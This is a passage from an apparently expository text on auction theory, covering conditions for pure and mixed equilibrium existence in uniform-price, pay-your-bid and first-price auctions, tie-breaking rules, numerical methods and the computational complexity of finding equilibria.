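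For example, suppose a bidder has utility u(x) = 1 − 2^(−x), which has constant absolute risk aversion, and values the units at 5 and 3. A first bid of 3 wins with probability 0.6, and a first bid of 4 wins with probability 0.85. A second bid of 2 wins with probability 0.4.

| Second bid | Expected utility with a first bid of 3 | With a first bid of 4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.025 |
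| 3 | 0.450 | 0.425 | −0.025 |

Raising the first bid increases the bidder's payoff if the second bid is 2 but not if it is 3, so the payoff is not even weakly quasisupermodular. Changing the order on types does not fix this, because the bidder's type is the same in both cases.

But a second bid of 3 for a unit worth 3 is never a best reply here, and Reny's theorem needs a condition only on best replies. If one bid is best for a type and another is best for a higher type, it is enough that their componentwise maximum is also best for the higher type. Reny uses the new order on types to prove this for bidders with constant absolute risk aversion.

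The two-unit case shows how constant absolute risk aversion helps. Since u(x + y) − u(x) = e^(−ax)u(y), the expected utility becomes

P₁(b₁) u(t₁ − b₁) + e^(−a(t₁ − b₁)) P₂(b₂) u(t₂ − b₂).

The surplus from the first unit only multiplies the second term by a positive number, so as long as the second bid stays below the first, the best second bid maximises P₂(b₂)u(t₂ − b₂) whatever the first bid is. This is the problem of a bidder in a first-price auction for one unit, and its solution rises with t₂. A higher t₂ also increases the maximum of P₂(b₂)u(t₂ − b₂), and because the factor multiplying this term grows with b₁, the bidder has more reason to raise the first bid. A higher t₁ can't make a higher first bid worse than a lower one, by the same calculation as in the uniform-price auction. Best bids for both units therefore rise with the type.

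The pay-your-bid auction has a monotone equilibrium on a bid grid when bidders have independent private values and constant absolute risk aversion. Single crossing in Reny's order holds for any risk-averse utility function, but the proof for best replies needs constant absolute risk aversion. With other utility functions, the best bid for the second unit can depend on the surplus from the first.

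### Bids on a continuum

When bids are restricted to a grid and private values are independent, purification is enough to give a pure equilibrium of the pay-your-bid auction, but extending the result to a continuum of bids requires monotone strategies. Before Reny's paper, nobody knew whether pay-your-bid auctions with risk-averse bidders and unrestricted bids had any pure equilibrium.

Reny proves that both formats have a pure-strategy equilibrium when values are private and bids can be any nonnegative number. In the uniform-price auction, the equilibrium uses no weakly dominated bids. All four results below assume independent types, and the equilibria are monotone in Reny's order.

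| Format | Permitted bids | Values | Risk attitude | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-price | Grid | Private or interdependent | Neutral or averse | Random order of bidders |
| Uniform-price | Continuum | Private | Neutral or averse | Any |
| Pay-your-bid | Grid | Private | Constant absolute risk aversion, or neutral | Random order of bidders |
| Pay-your-bid | Continuum | Private | Constant absolute risk aversion, or neutral | Any |

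On a grid, ties are common and affect whether the payoff is modular, so the tie-breaking rule matters. On the continuum, Reny shows that ties have probability zero in every equilibrium of the pay-your-bid auction, and in every equilibrium of the uniform-price auction that is monotone and undominated in the sense just described. The auctioneer can therefore use any tie-breaking rule, even one that would make the proof on the grid fail.

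### Affiliated types, packages and demand curves

Independence is harder to relax than risk neutrality. In a variant of the example with bidders 1 and 2, He and colleagues make both bidders risk-neutral and their types affiliated. With probability ½, t₁ is uniform on [2, 3] and t₂ on [0, 1]. Otherwise, t₁ is uniform on [3, 4] and t₂ on [4, 5].

If bidder 1's value is above 3, every undominated bid by bidder 2 is at least 4. Winning a second unit would then cost too much, and a losing second bid would only raise the price of the first, so bidder 1's second bid is 0. Monotonicity would require a second bid of 0 for values below 3 too, and bidder 2 would respond by bidding 1 when t₂ is below 1. But bidder 1 with a value of 2.5 would then rather buy both units at 1 each, for a profit of 3, than get one for nothing. So again no monotone equilibrium in undominated bids exists, this time because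 a higher value indicates a stronger rival and so leads to a lower bid.

McAdams (2002), in *Bidding Lower with Higher Values in Multi-Object Auction*, notes that in a first-price auction for one object with affiliated types, all equilibria are monotone over the types that sometimes win. For several identical units, McAdams gives examples of both uniform-price and pay-your-bid auctions in which, in every equilibrium, some bidder lowers the bids on *all* units as the type rises. In other examples, the bidders are symmetric and all of them lower their bids on some units. Positive results for correlated types must therefore be weaker. For example, De Castro's equilibria are monotone only among types with the same beliefs.

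When the objects differ and bidders can bid on packages, monotonicity can fail even if types are independent. McAdams's 2002 paper gives an example of such an auction, with pay-your-bid pricing, where in every equilibrium some bidder lowers their bids on some packages as their type rises. To prove that an equilibrium exists in such an auction, one would need a different order on types or a method that does not rely on monotone strategies.

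In a share auction, bidders submit demand curves for fractions of a divisible good, and a bidder's type can be a curve giving the value of each additional share. Reny's theorem allows such types and actions, but he does not apply it to share auctions. Doing so would require showing that bidders have monotone best replies.

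## Existence proofs that do not use single crossing

In some auctions, such as McAdams's example with package bids, bids fall as types rise in every equilibrium, so a proof that considers only monotone strategies cannot succeed. The main alternative is to look for an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Payoffs still jump at ties, so some authors replace continuity with weaker conditions that auctions can satisfy, while others look for a tie-breaking rule along with the equilibrium. For first-price auctions, an older approach solves equations for the bids.

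### Payoffs that players can secure

Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, showed that many payoff jumps do not prevent an equilibrium. Two of his conditions for existence are fairly easy to check.

A player can *secure* a payoff at a given list of strategies if one of the player's strategies earns at least that much even when the other players change theirs slightly. A game is payoff secure if, at every list of strategies, each player can secure a payoff as close as we like to their current one. This condition is weaker than continuity because the player may switch strategies to secure the payoff.

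The other condition, reciprocal upper semicontinuity, goes back to Simon (1987). It requires that if the players' strategies converge and one player's payoff jumps down at the limit, another player's payoff jumps up.

Price competition between two firms satisfies both conditions. Suppose each firm has a unit cost of 1, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheaper firm. If both firms charge 3, they share the customers and earn 100 each. If one firm charges 2.99 instead, it earns 199, even if its rival also lowers its price by less than a cent, so it can secure its 100. A firm that earns nothing or makes a loss can secure zero by charging 1. If firm 1 charges 3 and firm 2's price falls towards 3, firm 1's profit drops from 200 to 100 at the limit, but firm 2's rises from 0 to 100.

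Together, the two conditions guarantee a pure equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and convex, payoffs are bounded, and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in the player's own strategy. In the example, both firms charge 1.

Neither condition is enough alone. Suppose a single player picks a number from 0 to 1 and earns that number, except that picking 1 earns nothing. The game is payoff secure because there are no other players, but the player has no best choice. An example by Sion (1958) satisfies only the other condition. Two players each pick a number from 0 to 1. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if player 1 picks 0 and player 2 picks at most ½, or if player 1 picks 1 and player 2 picks more than ½. Given the other's choice, player 1 can always get the dollar and player 2 can always avoid paying it, so there is no pure equilibrium. Payoff security fails when player 1 picks 0 and player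 2 picks ½. Player 1 gets the dollar but cannot secure it, because picking 0 earns nothing if player 2 moves slightly above ½, and picking 1 earns nothing if player 2 stays at ½.

For each condition, Carmona (2003), in *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games*, gives examples that have no pure equilibria, not even approximate ones. According to Reny, payoff security guarantees approximate equilibria if the most that each player can earn also varies continuously with the others' strategies.

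### A first-price auction that fails one of the conditions

In an auction, payoffs are usually not quasi-concave in the bid. In the earlier example, a bidder has value 0.90 and the rival bids 0.20 or 0.50 with equal probability. A bid of 0.21 earns 0.345 and a bid of 0.51 earns 0.39, but a bid of 0.36, halfway between them, earns only 0.27. Allowing mixed strategies restores quasi-concavity, because a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. But if we treat each mixed strategy as a single choice, the "pure" equilibrium that the theorem provides is a mixed equilibrium of the auction.

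The next difficulty is reciprocal upper semicontinuity. In an example by Reny, two bidders have independent private values, uniform on [1, 3], and a fair coin breaks ties. Suppose each bidder bids slightly less than 1 if their value is at most 2, and exactly 1 if it is higher. A bidder with a high value wins three quarters of the time and gains 1.5 per win on average. A bidder with a low value wins a quarter of the time and gains about 0.5 per win on average. Each bidder's expected payoff is therefore about 0.625.

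As the lower bid rises to 1, the limit is that everyone bids 1. Each bidder then wins half the time and gains 1 on average when they win, for a payoff of 0.5. *Both* payoffs jump down at the limit because the bidder with the lower value sometimes wins the coin toss.

Reny's more general condition, better-reply security, covers this case. It requires that whenever a list of strategies is not an equilibrium, and the players' payoffs approach some limit as their strategies converge to that list, at least one player can secure more than their own limiting payoff. In the example, a bidder can switch to always bidding 1.125. If the rival still bids less than this with probability at least 6/7, the bidder earns at least 6/7 × 0.875 = 0.75, which exceeds 0.625.

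The same deviation works no matter how the strategies approach the limit. The higher of the two values averages 7/3 and the price is close to 1, so the bidders' limiting payoffs add up to at most 4/3. At least one bidder therefore gets at most 2/3, which is less than 0.75.

Reny proved that a large class of first-price auctions is better-reply secure and so has a mixed equilibrium under the usual tie-breaking rule. The theorem does not show that the equilibrium is pure or monotone.

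### A proof with finitely many deviations

Later papers let players secure their payoffs with several strategies instead of one. Reny gives a very general condition of this kind for mixed equilibria. It requires that every list of mixed strategies that is not an equilibrium have a neighbourhood and a finite set of deviations such that, at each point of the neighbourhood, some player gains from one of these deviations.

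If the game had no equilibrium, these neighbourhoods would cover the set of mixed-strategy profiles. Because that set is compact, finitely many of them would cover it, so a single finite list of deviations would include a profitable one at every profile. By Nash's theorem, the game in which players may choose only from this list has a mixed equilibrium. That equilibrium is also a mixed-strategy profile in the original game, and no deviation on the list is profitable there. This is a contradiction, so the original game has an equilibrium.

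### Tests for Bayesian games

Neighbourhoods of mixed strategies can be hard to work with. Carbonell-Nicolau and McLean (2018) found a test that uses only actions and pure strategies. It applies if action sets are compact and types are not too strongly dependent, in the same sense as in Milgrom and Weber's theorem on mixed equilibria. A mixed equilibrium then exists if two conditions hold:

- For every list of types, the sum of the players' payoffs never jumps down when their actions converge.
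- For every pure strategy, the player has another pure strategy that earns almost as much or more for every list of types and every choice of actions by the others, even if the others then change their actions slightly.

First-price auctions that break ties with a coin toss tend to fail one of these conditions. Suppose two bidders have private values of 0.90 and 0.50, and both bid 0.40. The first gains 0.50 if she wins and the second gains 0.10 if he wins, so the expected sum of payoffs is 0.30. If the first bidder bids slightly more, the sum is almost 0.50, so it jumps down at the tie.

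If the object has a common value, the bidders' payoffs add up to the value minus the price, whoever wins, so their sum doesn't jump. But the second condition fails, because there may be no bid that protects a bidder's payoff against every type of rival. Suppose a bidder ties at 0.40 and the object is worth 0.60 or 0.20, depending on the rival's type. If the bidder keeps the bid at 0.40 or lowers it, the rival can win the object when it is worth 0.60 by bidding slightly more. If the bidder raises the bid, the expected loss when the object is worth 0.20 doubles from 0.10 to 0.20.

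*Equilibrium Existence in Games with Ties* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2023) made better-reply security easier to apply to Bayesian games whose payoffs jump only at ties. Its applications include all-pay contests and auctions with common values.

With private values, giving ties to the bidder with the highest value would also help. The sum of payoffs in the example is then 0.50 at the tie and does not jump down. But the auctioneer doesn't know the values and would have to learn them from the bidders.

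### Tie-breaking rules as part of the solution

Simon and Zame (1990) proposed leaving the outcome of ties open and looking for a tie-breaking rule and an equilibrium together. In price competition, for example, customers need not divide evenly between firms that charge the same price. Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 1 and firm 2 a unit cost of 2. If customers split evenly at equal prices, there is no pure equilibrium, because when both charge 2, firm 1 wants to charge slightly less, but no price below 2 is best. If all customers go to firm 1 at equal prices, both firms charging 2 is an equilibrium.

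Simon and Zame proved that some division of this kind supports a mixed equilibrium if strategy sets are compact and the possible payoffs at each point form a convex set that varies suitably with the strategies. Their theorem does not cover private information. Applying it to whole strategies in a Bayesian game could give expected payoffs that no tie-breaking rule produces. The right winner of a tie may also depend on the bidders' types, which they may not want to reveal.

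*Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2002) solves both problems. In its model, players report their types along with their actions, and the tie-breaking rule may depend on the reports. The paper proves that a general class of games has an equilibrium, usually in mixed strategies, with a tie-breaking rule under which nobody gains by lying. The rule comes from equilibria on finer and finer grids, like the surrogate rule in Reny and Zamir's proof.

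With private values, the auctioneer can implement such a rule by holding a second-price auction among the tied bidders. They then have no reason to misstate their values, and the bidder with the highest value wins. Maskin and Riley used this device in their work on first-price auctions.

The tie-breaking rule may have to depend on types. In the auction where each bidder values the object at 5 plus their own type minus four times the rival's, the object is worth at least 5 against a rival of type 0. But even if the bidder with the higher type always wins, the object is worth only 5 + 2/3 − 4/3, or about 4.33, to the winner on average, so the lowest bids must be well below 5. Bidders with low types therefore want to outbid one another, and in a monotone equilibrium some types of both bidders would have to tie at the lowest bid. A coin toss cannot sustain this tie, because if the tied bidder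 with the lower type is willing to win at that price, the one with the higher type strictly gains from winning and wants to bid slightly more.

Jackson and his co-authors originally claimed that this auction has no equilibrium under any tie-breaking rule that ignores types. Andreas Blume found a counterexample, which Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2004) explain in *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games”*. In it, all ties go to bidder 1, and bidder 2 always bids 3.5. Bidder 1 also bids 3.5 if their type is at least ½, and otherwise bids 3.5 minus a tiny multiple of their type.

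Given bidder 2's average type of ½, the object is worth 3 + t₁ to bidder 1, so bidder 1 wants to win at 3.5 exactly when t₁ is at least ½. Bidder 2 wins against the lower types, which average ¼, and gains 0.5 + t₂ per win. If bidder 2 bid slightly less, it would first lose to bidder 1's lowest types, against which winning is most valuable. The equilibrium is not monotone, because bidder 1's bid falls as its type rises towards ½ and then jumps back to 3.5.

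The original proof assumed that any equilibrium could be made monotone, and it relied on a published proposition by Maskin and Riley. The example refutes both the assumption and the proposition. Bids need to rise with type only where they have a positive chance of winning, and bidder 1's lower types never win, so their bids need not rise with type.

A small change to the auction restores the original claim. With probability below 1/200, the auctioneer has a second unit, draws a random number between 0 and 6, and gives a free unit to every bidder whose bid exceeds it. A higher bid then always improves the chance of winning, so any equilibrium can be made monotone. Jackson and colleagues prove that no rule that ignores types gives an equilibrium in this version.

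### Private values make the tie-breaking rule irrelevant

Jackson and Swinkels (2005), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions*, prove that equilibria exist under ordinary tie-breaking rules. They start from an equilibrium with a special rule and show that ties have probability zero. In a first-price auction, for example, a tied bidder has a reason to raise or lower the bid slightly unless the bidder's value equals the tied bid, which has probability zero when the distribution of values is atomless. The auctioneer can then replace the special rule with any other without affecting the equilibrium.

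The theorem covers all standard pricing rules, reserve prices, entry fees and bidders who want several units. It was the first general existence result for double auctions. The equilibrium may be mixed. No trade is always a possible outcome in a double auction, so the paper includes a separate theorem on equilibria with a positive probability of trade. *Corrigendum to "Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Actions"* later corrected this separate theorem.

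In *Pure Equilibrium Strategies in Multi-unit Auctions with Private Value Bidders*, Břeský proves that an equilibrium in weakly increasing pure strategies exists for a class of auctions that includes the uniform-price, pay-your-bid, all-pay and Vickrey formats. In many cases, one can turn any equilibrium of such an auction into a pure one.

### A second-price auction with no reasonable equilibrium

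The argument against ties fails when values are partly private and partly common. Jackson (2005), in *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions*, gives an example hardly more complicated than the standard models.

The following version has two bidders. Each bidder's value is the sum of a private part, which is 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60 dollars with equal probability, and a common part, which is 0 or 40 dollars. Bidders know their own private part. They usually also learn the common part, but with a small probability they learn nothing about it. A coin toss breaks ties.

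A bidder who knows the common part bids their value. An uninformed bidder whose private part is 0 has a value of either 0 or 40.

- If this bidder bids between 6 and 40, the rivals they beat almost always know that the common part is 0, because rivals who know that it is 40 bid at least 40. The bidder would pay up to 40 dollars for an object that is almost certainly worthless, so they should bid less than 6.
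- Only rivals whose private part is also 0 bid less than 6. If such a rival knows that the object is worthless, the rival bids 0, and beating them costs nothing. If the rival is uninformed too, the object is worth 20 on average, so the bidder wants to win at any price below 6. But the rival reasons in the same way, and they cannot both outbid each other.

The auction therefore has no symmetric equilibrium and no equilibrium in undominated strategies, whether pure or mixed. It has a trivial equilibrium in which one bidder always bids 100 and the other always bids 0. A symmetric equilibrium exists if values are entirely private or entirely common, but for any mixture of the two, none exists when the steps in the private part and the chance of being uninformed are small enough.

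Jackson considers three possible ways to restore existence. The first is a finite bid grid, which guarantees at least a mixed equilibrium. The second is to give ties to the bidder with the highest private part. The two uninformed bidders can then both bid exactly 6, because they lose ties against informed rivals who value the object at 6. Jackson warns that such an equilibrium is fragile, because ties occur with positive probability and a small change in the rule can destroy it. The third is to replace the discrete private parts with an atomless distribution. This might work, but Jackson found it hard to prove because a bidder may prefer not to win a tie, since a rival with a high private part may bid high even when he knows that the common part is low. In 2005, Jackson considered existence with multidimensional types and ordinary tie-breaking an open problem, and it was unclear whether first-price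 auctions have the same difficulty.

### Solving for the bids with differential equations

In a first-price auction with two bidders and independent private values, one can look for the strategies directly. Let φ₁(b) and φ₂(b) be the values at which the two bidders bid b, and let F₁ and F₂ be the distributions of their values on [0, 1]. The earlier first-order condition, applied to each bidder, gives two differential equations:

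d ln F₂(φ₂(b))/db = 1/(φ₁(b) − b),

d ln F₁(φ₁(b))/db = 1/(φ₂(b) − b).

The denominators are the bidders' gains from winning. A bidder with value 0 bids 0. Both bidders must have the same highest bid, because a bidder whose highest bid exceeded the rival's could lower it and still win.

At a bid of 0, φ₁(b) − b is zero, so the right side is infinite and the usual existence theorem for differential equations does not apply. One can instead guess the top bid B and solve the equations downwards from there. If both values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v bids

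v/2 + (B − ½)/v.

With B = 0.58, the bid equals the value at v = 0.4, and lower types would bid more than their value. With B = 0.42, the bid is zero at v = 0.4, and lower types would need negative bids. Only B = ½ gives an equilibrium. When the distributions differ, there is usually no formula, but one can still show that some top bid between those that are too high and those that are too low gives an equilibrium.

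The last step is to check that the bids are optimal. If bidder 1 has value v and bids b, the expected payoff changes with b at the rate

F₂(φ₂(b)) [(v − b)/(φ₁(b) − b) − 1].

This is positive if v exceeds φ₁(b) and negative if v is below it. Bidder 1 therefore gains by raising any bid that is too low and lowering any bid that is too high. This step is a form of single crossing, so the method still uses the idea behind Athey's condition without assuming the condition itself.

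Lebrun (1999) used differential equations for any number of asymmetric bidders with independent private values. Lizzeri and Persico (2000) studied two asymmetric bidders with affiliated types and interdependent values in several auction formats with a reserve price. With interdependent values, a reserve price can remove the difficulty at the lowest type that bids. Suppose the object is worth the average of two independent uniform types, and the reserve price is 0.30. The lowest type that bids is 0.4, because the object is worth 0.30 on average to that type when the rival stays out. Against a rival of type 0.4, the object is worth 0.40, so the gain in the denominator is 0.10 instead of zero.

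Maskin and Riley (2000) instead take limits of auctions with finitely many types. Their results cover asymmetric bidders with affiliated private values or with independent types. Govindan and Wilson prove existence for interdependent values without using affiliation. They assume that types have a continuous density, that values never fall as types rise, and that certain conditional expectations of a bidder's value rise strictly with the bidder's own type. Their proof covers two symmetric bidders.

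### Choosing a method

| Method | Auctions covered | Equilibrium | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-reply security | Many first-price auctions; some contests and common-value auctions | Mixed | The auction's own |
| Endogenous tie-breaking | Very general, including interdependent values and multidimensional types | Mixed | Found with the strategies; may depend on reported types |
| Jackson and Swinkels | Single and double auctions with private values | Mixed | Any |
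| Differential equations | First-price auctions with independent private values; some two-bidder auctions with affiliated types | Pure and increasing | Any |
| Limits of auctions with finitely many types | First-price auctions with affiliated private values or independent types | Pure and monotone | The auction's own |

With private values, Jackson and Swinkels's theorem is usually the quickest way to prove that some equilibrium exists. If types are also independent and each bidder wants one unit, De Castro's argument often shows that the equilibrium is pure. In a first-price auction, for example, single crossing is strict whenever the higher of two bids wins more often, so almost every type that sometimes wins has only one best bid.

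This argument fails for affiliated private values, where single crossing holds only against monotone rivals. For a single-object first-price auction, the theorem by Reny and Zamir (2004) is a better choice, and it also covers interdependent values. If types have several dimensions and values are interdependent, the general options are a finite bid grid or a tie-breaking rule that depends on types. Either kind of equilibrium may do little to justify first-order conditions, which require a continuum of bids and no ties that matter.

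## Computing an equilibrium and testing whether it is unique

Equilibrium bids in an asymmetric auction usually have no formula, so an economist who wants to know how a merger between two bidders would affect prices has to compute them. Athey points out that her existence proof also suggests an algorithm:

1. Choose a bid grid and guess every bidder's jump points.
2. For each bidder, compute the jump points that are optimal against the others' current ones.
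3. Adjust the guess until the optimal jump points equal the guessed ones.
4. Repeat on a finer grid.

### Searching for the jump points

The second step is easy because, with private values, each bid's payoff is a straight line in the bidder's value, so the jump points lie where the highest lines cross. Ties complicate the calculation of the chance of winning with a bid b, because each rival who does not bid more than b may bid less than b or exactly b. With 20 rivals, this gives over a million combinations. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) avoid listing them by adding one rival at a time and recording only the probability of each possible number of ties. Suppose each of two rivals bids less than b with probability 0.5 and exactly b with probability 0.2. The chances that no rival bids more than b and that zero, one or two rivals tie are then 0.25, 0.20 and 0.04, so b wins with probability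 0.25 + 0.20/2 + 0.04/3, or about 0.363.

The third step is harder. The simplest approach is to replace the guess with the best replies and repeat. Athey notes that this procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and it did not appear to converge in her numerical trials.

In the auction with two bidders and uniform values, if the only permitted bids are 0 and 1/4, the best reply to a rival with jump point x is the jump point (1 + x)/4. Starting from 0, repeated best replies give 0.25, 0.3125 and 0.328, and approach the equilibrium at 1/3. On a fine grid, repeated best replies can overshoot. Suppose that bids rise in steps of 0.01 and that the rival moves up to bids of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 at the values 0.59, 0.61 and 0.63. A bid of 0.30 then wins with probability 0.60 and a bid of 0.31 with probability 0.62, so the best reply is to move up to 0.31 at the value 0.61, as the rival does. If the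 rival instead moves up to 0.32 at the value 0.64, a bid of 0.31 wins with probability 0.625, and the best reply is to move up to it at 0.55, so raising one of the rival's jump points by 0.01 lowers the other bidder's by 0.06.

One of Athey's remedies is to move the guess only part of the way to the best reply. Suppose there is a single jump point, and an error of 0.01 in the guess leads to an error of −0.06 in the best reply. Moving a tenth of the way would leave an error of 0.9 × 0.01 − 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.003 in the new guess.

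The other remedy is a quasi-Newton method, which estimates how the best replies respond to each jump point and uses these estimates to choose the next guess. Each jump point affects only three of a rival's optimal jump points, the corresponding one and its two neighbours, so by Athey's count the method needs only three calculations per bidder. With two bidders and 100 jump points each, six calculations are enough to estimate all 40,000 responses. She reports that both remedies solved several examples in her 1997 working paper. She also suggests using the algorithm for common-value auctions with asymmetric bidders, about which very little was known at the time.

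### Solving the differential equations numerically

The main alternative is to guess the top bid and solve the first-order conditions downwards from there. According to Athey, no general numerical algorithm for asymmetric first-price auctions existed before Marshall and colleagues published theirs in 1994. Computation is difficult because the differential equations are ill-behaved near the lowest value.

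A tiny error in the top bid can make the computed strategy useless at low values. With two bidders and uniform values, a top bid of B leads to the strategy v/2 + (B − ½)/v. If B is too high by 0.0001, the bid at v = 0.5 is too high by only 0.0002, but the bid at v = 0.01 is too high by 0.01. The computed bid at v = 0.01 is therefore 0.015 instead of 0.005 and exceeds the bidder's value.

If bidders' values have different ranges, their highest bids may differ too. For example, two bidders with low values will stop at a price where two bidders with much higher values are still competing with each other. The solver then has to find several highest bids. On a grid, the best-reply calculation determines them automatically. The grid method also needs no derivatives of the strategies, but its answer is exact only for the chosen grid.

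### Which auctions are hard to solve

Computer scientists have asked whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find equilibria in every first-price auction. The number of steps in such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Many of their results concern PPAD, a class of search problems in which following a path always leads to a solution, though the path may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and is as hard as any problem in the class. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is PPAD-complete, and researchers widely believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for PPAD-complete problems.

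The table summarises results for first-price auctions with private values and finitely many permitted bids. With subjective beliefs, two bidders can disagree about the distribution of a third bidder's value. "Approximate" means that no bidder can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

| Values | Beliefs | Tie-breaking rule | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Independent, subjective | Fair lottery | Find an approximate pure equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
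| Continuous | Independent, common prior | Special rule for two- and three-way ties | Find an approximate pure equilibrium | PPAD-complete |
| Continuous | Independent, common prior | Fair lottery | Find an approximate pure equilibrium | Polynomial for any fixed accuracy |
| Continuous | Independent, identical bidders | Fair lottery | Find an approximate pure equilibrium | Polynomial even for high accuracy |
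| Discrete | Independent, subjective | Fair lottery | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-complete |
| Discrete | Correlated, common prior | Fair lottery | Decide whether a pure equilibrium exists | NP-hard |
| Discrete | Correlated, common prior | Fair lottery | Find an approximate mixed equilibrium | PPAD-complete |

The first result is from the 2021 paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. All the auctions it covers have a monotone equilibrium, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not imply that anyone can find it quickly. Chen and Peng (2023) proved the second and third results in *Complexity of Equilibria in First-Price Auctions under General Tie-Breaking Rules*. The NP-completeness result for discrete values is from a 2024 paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues. The last result in the table, from *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated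 Priors* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, October 2026), shows that the problem stays hard even with only three permitted bids.

The PPAD-hardness proofs construct auctions that work like circuits. A circuit here consists of variables linked by simple rules, such as "w equals u + v, but at most 1", and the rules may form loops. Finding values that approximately satisfy all the rules is known to be PPAD-hard. In the 2026 proof, each variable is the probability that a particular bidder makes the higher of two bids, and the auction makes it optimal for bidders to bid so that these probabilities satisfy the rules.

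The main obstacle is that bidders influence each other. Bidder w should respond to u and v, but u and v also respond to w, and their response can break the rules that determine their bids. Subjective beliefs make this easy to avoid, because w can believe that everyone except u and v has value zero, while u and v can disregard w. With independent values and a common prior, everyone faces almost the same rivals, so Chen and Peng use the tie-breaking rule to create the necessary differences.

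Chen and colleagues use correlation instead. They start with a simpler game in which everyone bids and a lottery then selects at most four bidders to compete. Two bidders represent each variable, and the second copies the first. The copying auctions give the first bidder the same payoff from either bid, so they do not affect that bidder's choice. The second bidder can then serve as an input to other rules, whose auctions do not influence it much because they occur far less often than the copying auctions. Chen and colleagues turn this game into an ordinary auction by using a joint distribution of values in which every bidder outside the selected group has value zero.

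Distributions of this kind are not affiliated, because the high values of two different groups never occur together. For affiliated private values, the paper on correlated priors by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gives algorithms that run in polynomial time for any fixed accuracy if the number of bidders is fixed or the bidders are symmetric. The standard case of independent private values with asymmetric bidders, a common prior and a fair lottery remains open. Chen and Peng's algorithm finds an equilibrium of any fixed accuracy for this case, but its running time may grow exponentially with the accuracy.

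These hardness results concern the worst case, and the proofs use many bidders. The 2021 paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of bidders and bids, provided that the value distributions are piecewise polynomial. The algorithm solves a system of polynomial inequalities, and Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues acknowledge that programming it would be highly technical. For an auction with five bidders, Athey's numerical methods are probably more practical, though they come with no guarantee.

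### A fast algorithm for identical bidders

When bidders' values are independent and have the same distribution, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed in 2026 that one can guess a single number, the equilibrium payoff U of a bidder with the highest possible value, instead of searching for all the jump points at once. The guess determines the top jump point, which determines the next one, and so on down to the lowest bid.

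Suppose two bidders have uniform values and may bid 0 or 1/4. A bidder with value 1 bids 1/4 and wins with probability (1 + x)/2, where x is the value at which the bid jumps from 0 to 1/4. Her expected payoff is U = (3/4)(1 + x)/2, so a given U determines x. A bidder with value x must be indifferent between the two bids, which determines s, the value at which bidders start to bid 0. In equilibrium s must be 0, because even the lowest types bid.

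| Guess for U | Jump point x | Starting value s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.280 | −0.143 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.387 | 0.103 |

If s is positive, the guess was too high, and if s would have to be negative, it was too low. The algorithm repeatedly halves the interval that contains the right guess. Each halving adds about the same amount of accuracy, so the running time grows only with the number of digits required. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the computed jump points change continuously with U, including when the equilibrium skips some bids.

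Symmetric auctions with a continuum of bids have an explicit formula for the equilibrium, but this does not always make them easier to solve than auctions with a grid of bids. If an algorithm can only evaluate the value distribution at chosen points, the number of evaluations must grow in proportion to 1/ε on the continuum, where ε is the permitted error, but only as a power of log(1/ε) on a grid. The formula can still help when the grid is fine. In the paper on correlated priors, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues round the continuum strategy to the permitted bids and bound the resulting error. For n bidders and densities within fixed positive bounds, they recommend bid steps smaller than 1/n² of the range of values, which is 1% of the range for ten bidders.

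### Learning methods and checks on the answer

Another approach is to simulate repeated auctions in which bidders adjust their bids based on past results. This kind of learning need not lead to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If no bidder could have done noticeably better on average with a fixed strategy, play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which bids may be correlated and no bidder gains by committing in advance to another strategy. Every Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but there may be other coarse correlated equilibria. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues cite a uniqueness result by Ahunbay and Bichler (2025) for coarse correlated equilibria in standard first-price and all-pay auctions. Where the coarse correlated equilibrium is unique, such learning can only lead to the Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

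We can check a computed equilibrium on a grid even if the method that produced it has no convergence proof. With private values, it is enough to compare bids at the jump points. Filos-Ratsikas et al. (2021) show that this takes polynomial time, even with many bidders.

The check measures how much a bidder could gain by deviating, which can be small even when the bids are noticeably far from an equilibrium. With two bidders, uniform values and a continuum of bids, a bidder with value v who bids b against an equilibrium rival loses 2(b − v/2)² in expected payoff compared with the best bid. A bid that is off by 0.05 therefore lowers the expected payoff by only 0.005, although the highest equilibrium bid is 0.5. Finding strategies close to an exact equilibrium is a separate problem. The 2021 paper links it to another complexity class, FIXP, which covers exact fixed points that may be irrational.

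### When there is only one equilibrium

If an auction has several equilibria, the one computed may not be the one bidders play. An economist studying a merger could also compute one kind of equilibrium before the merger and another kind after it, and mistake the difference for an effect of the merger.

The earlier example of a bidder who never wins shows how large the differences can be. That bidder's value is at most 0.3. On a fine grid with step h, there is an equilibrium in which that bidder bids 0.4 − h and the rival bids 0.4, so the seller earns 0.4. There is another in which they bid 0.6 − h and 0.6, and the seller earns 0.6. Forbidding bids above a bidder's value eliminates both equilibria, which is one reason the computational papers impose this restriction.

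Trying many starting points may reveal other equilibria, but it cannot prove that no others exist. Lebrun observes in *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium* that a uniqueness theorem saves researchers who have computed one equilibrium from looking for others.

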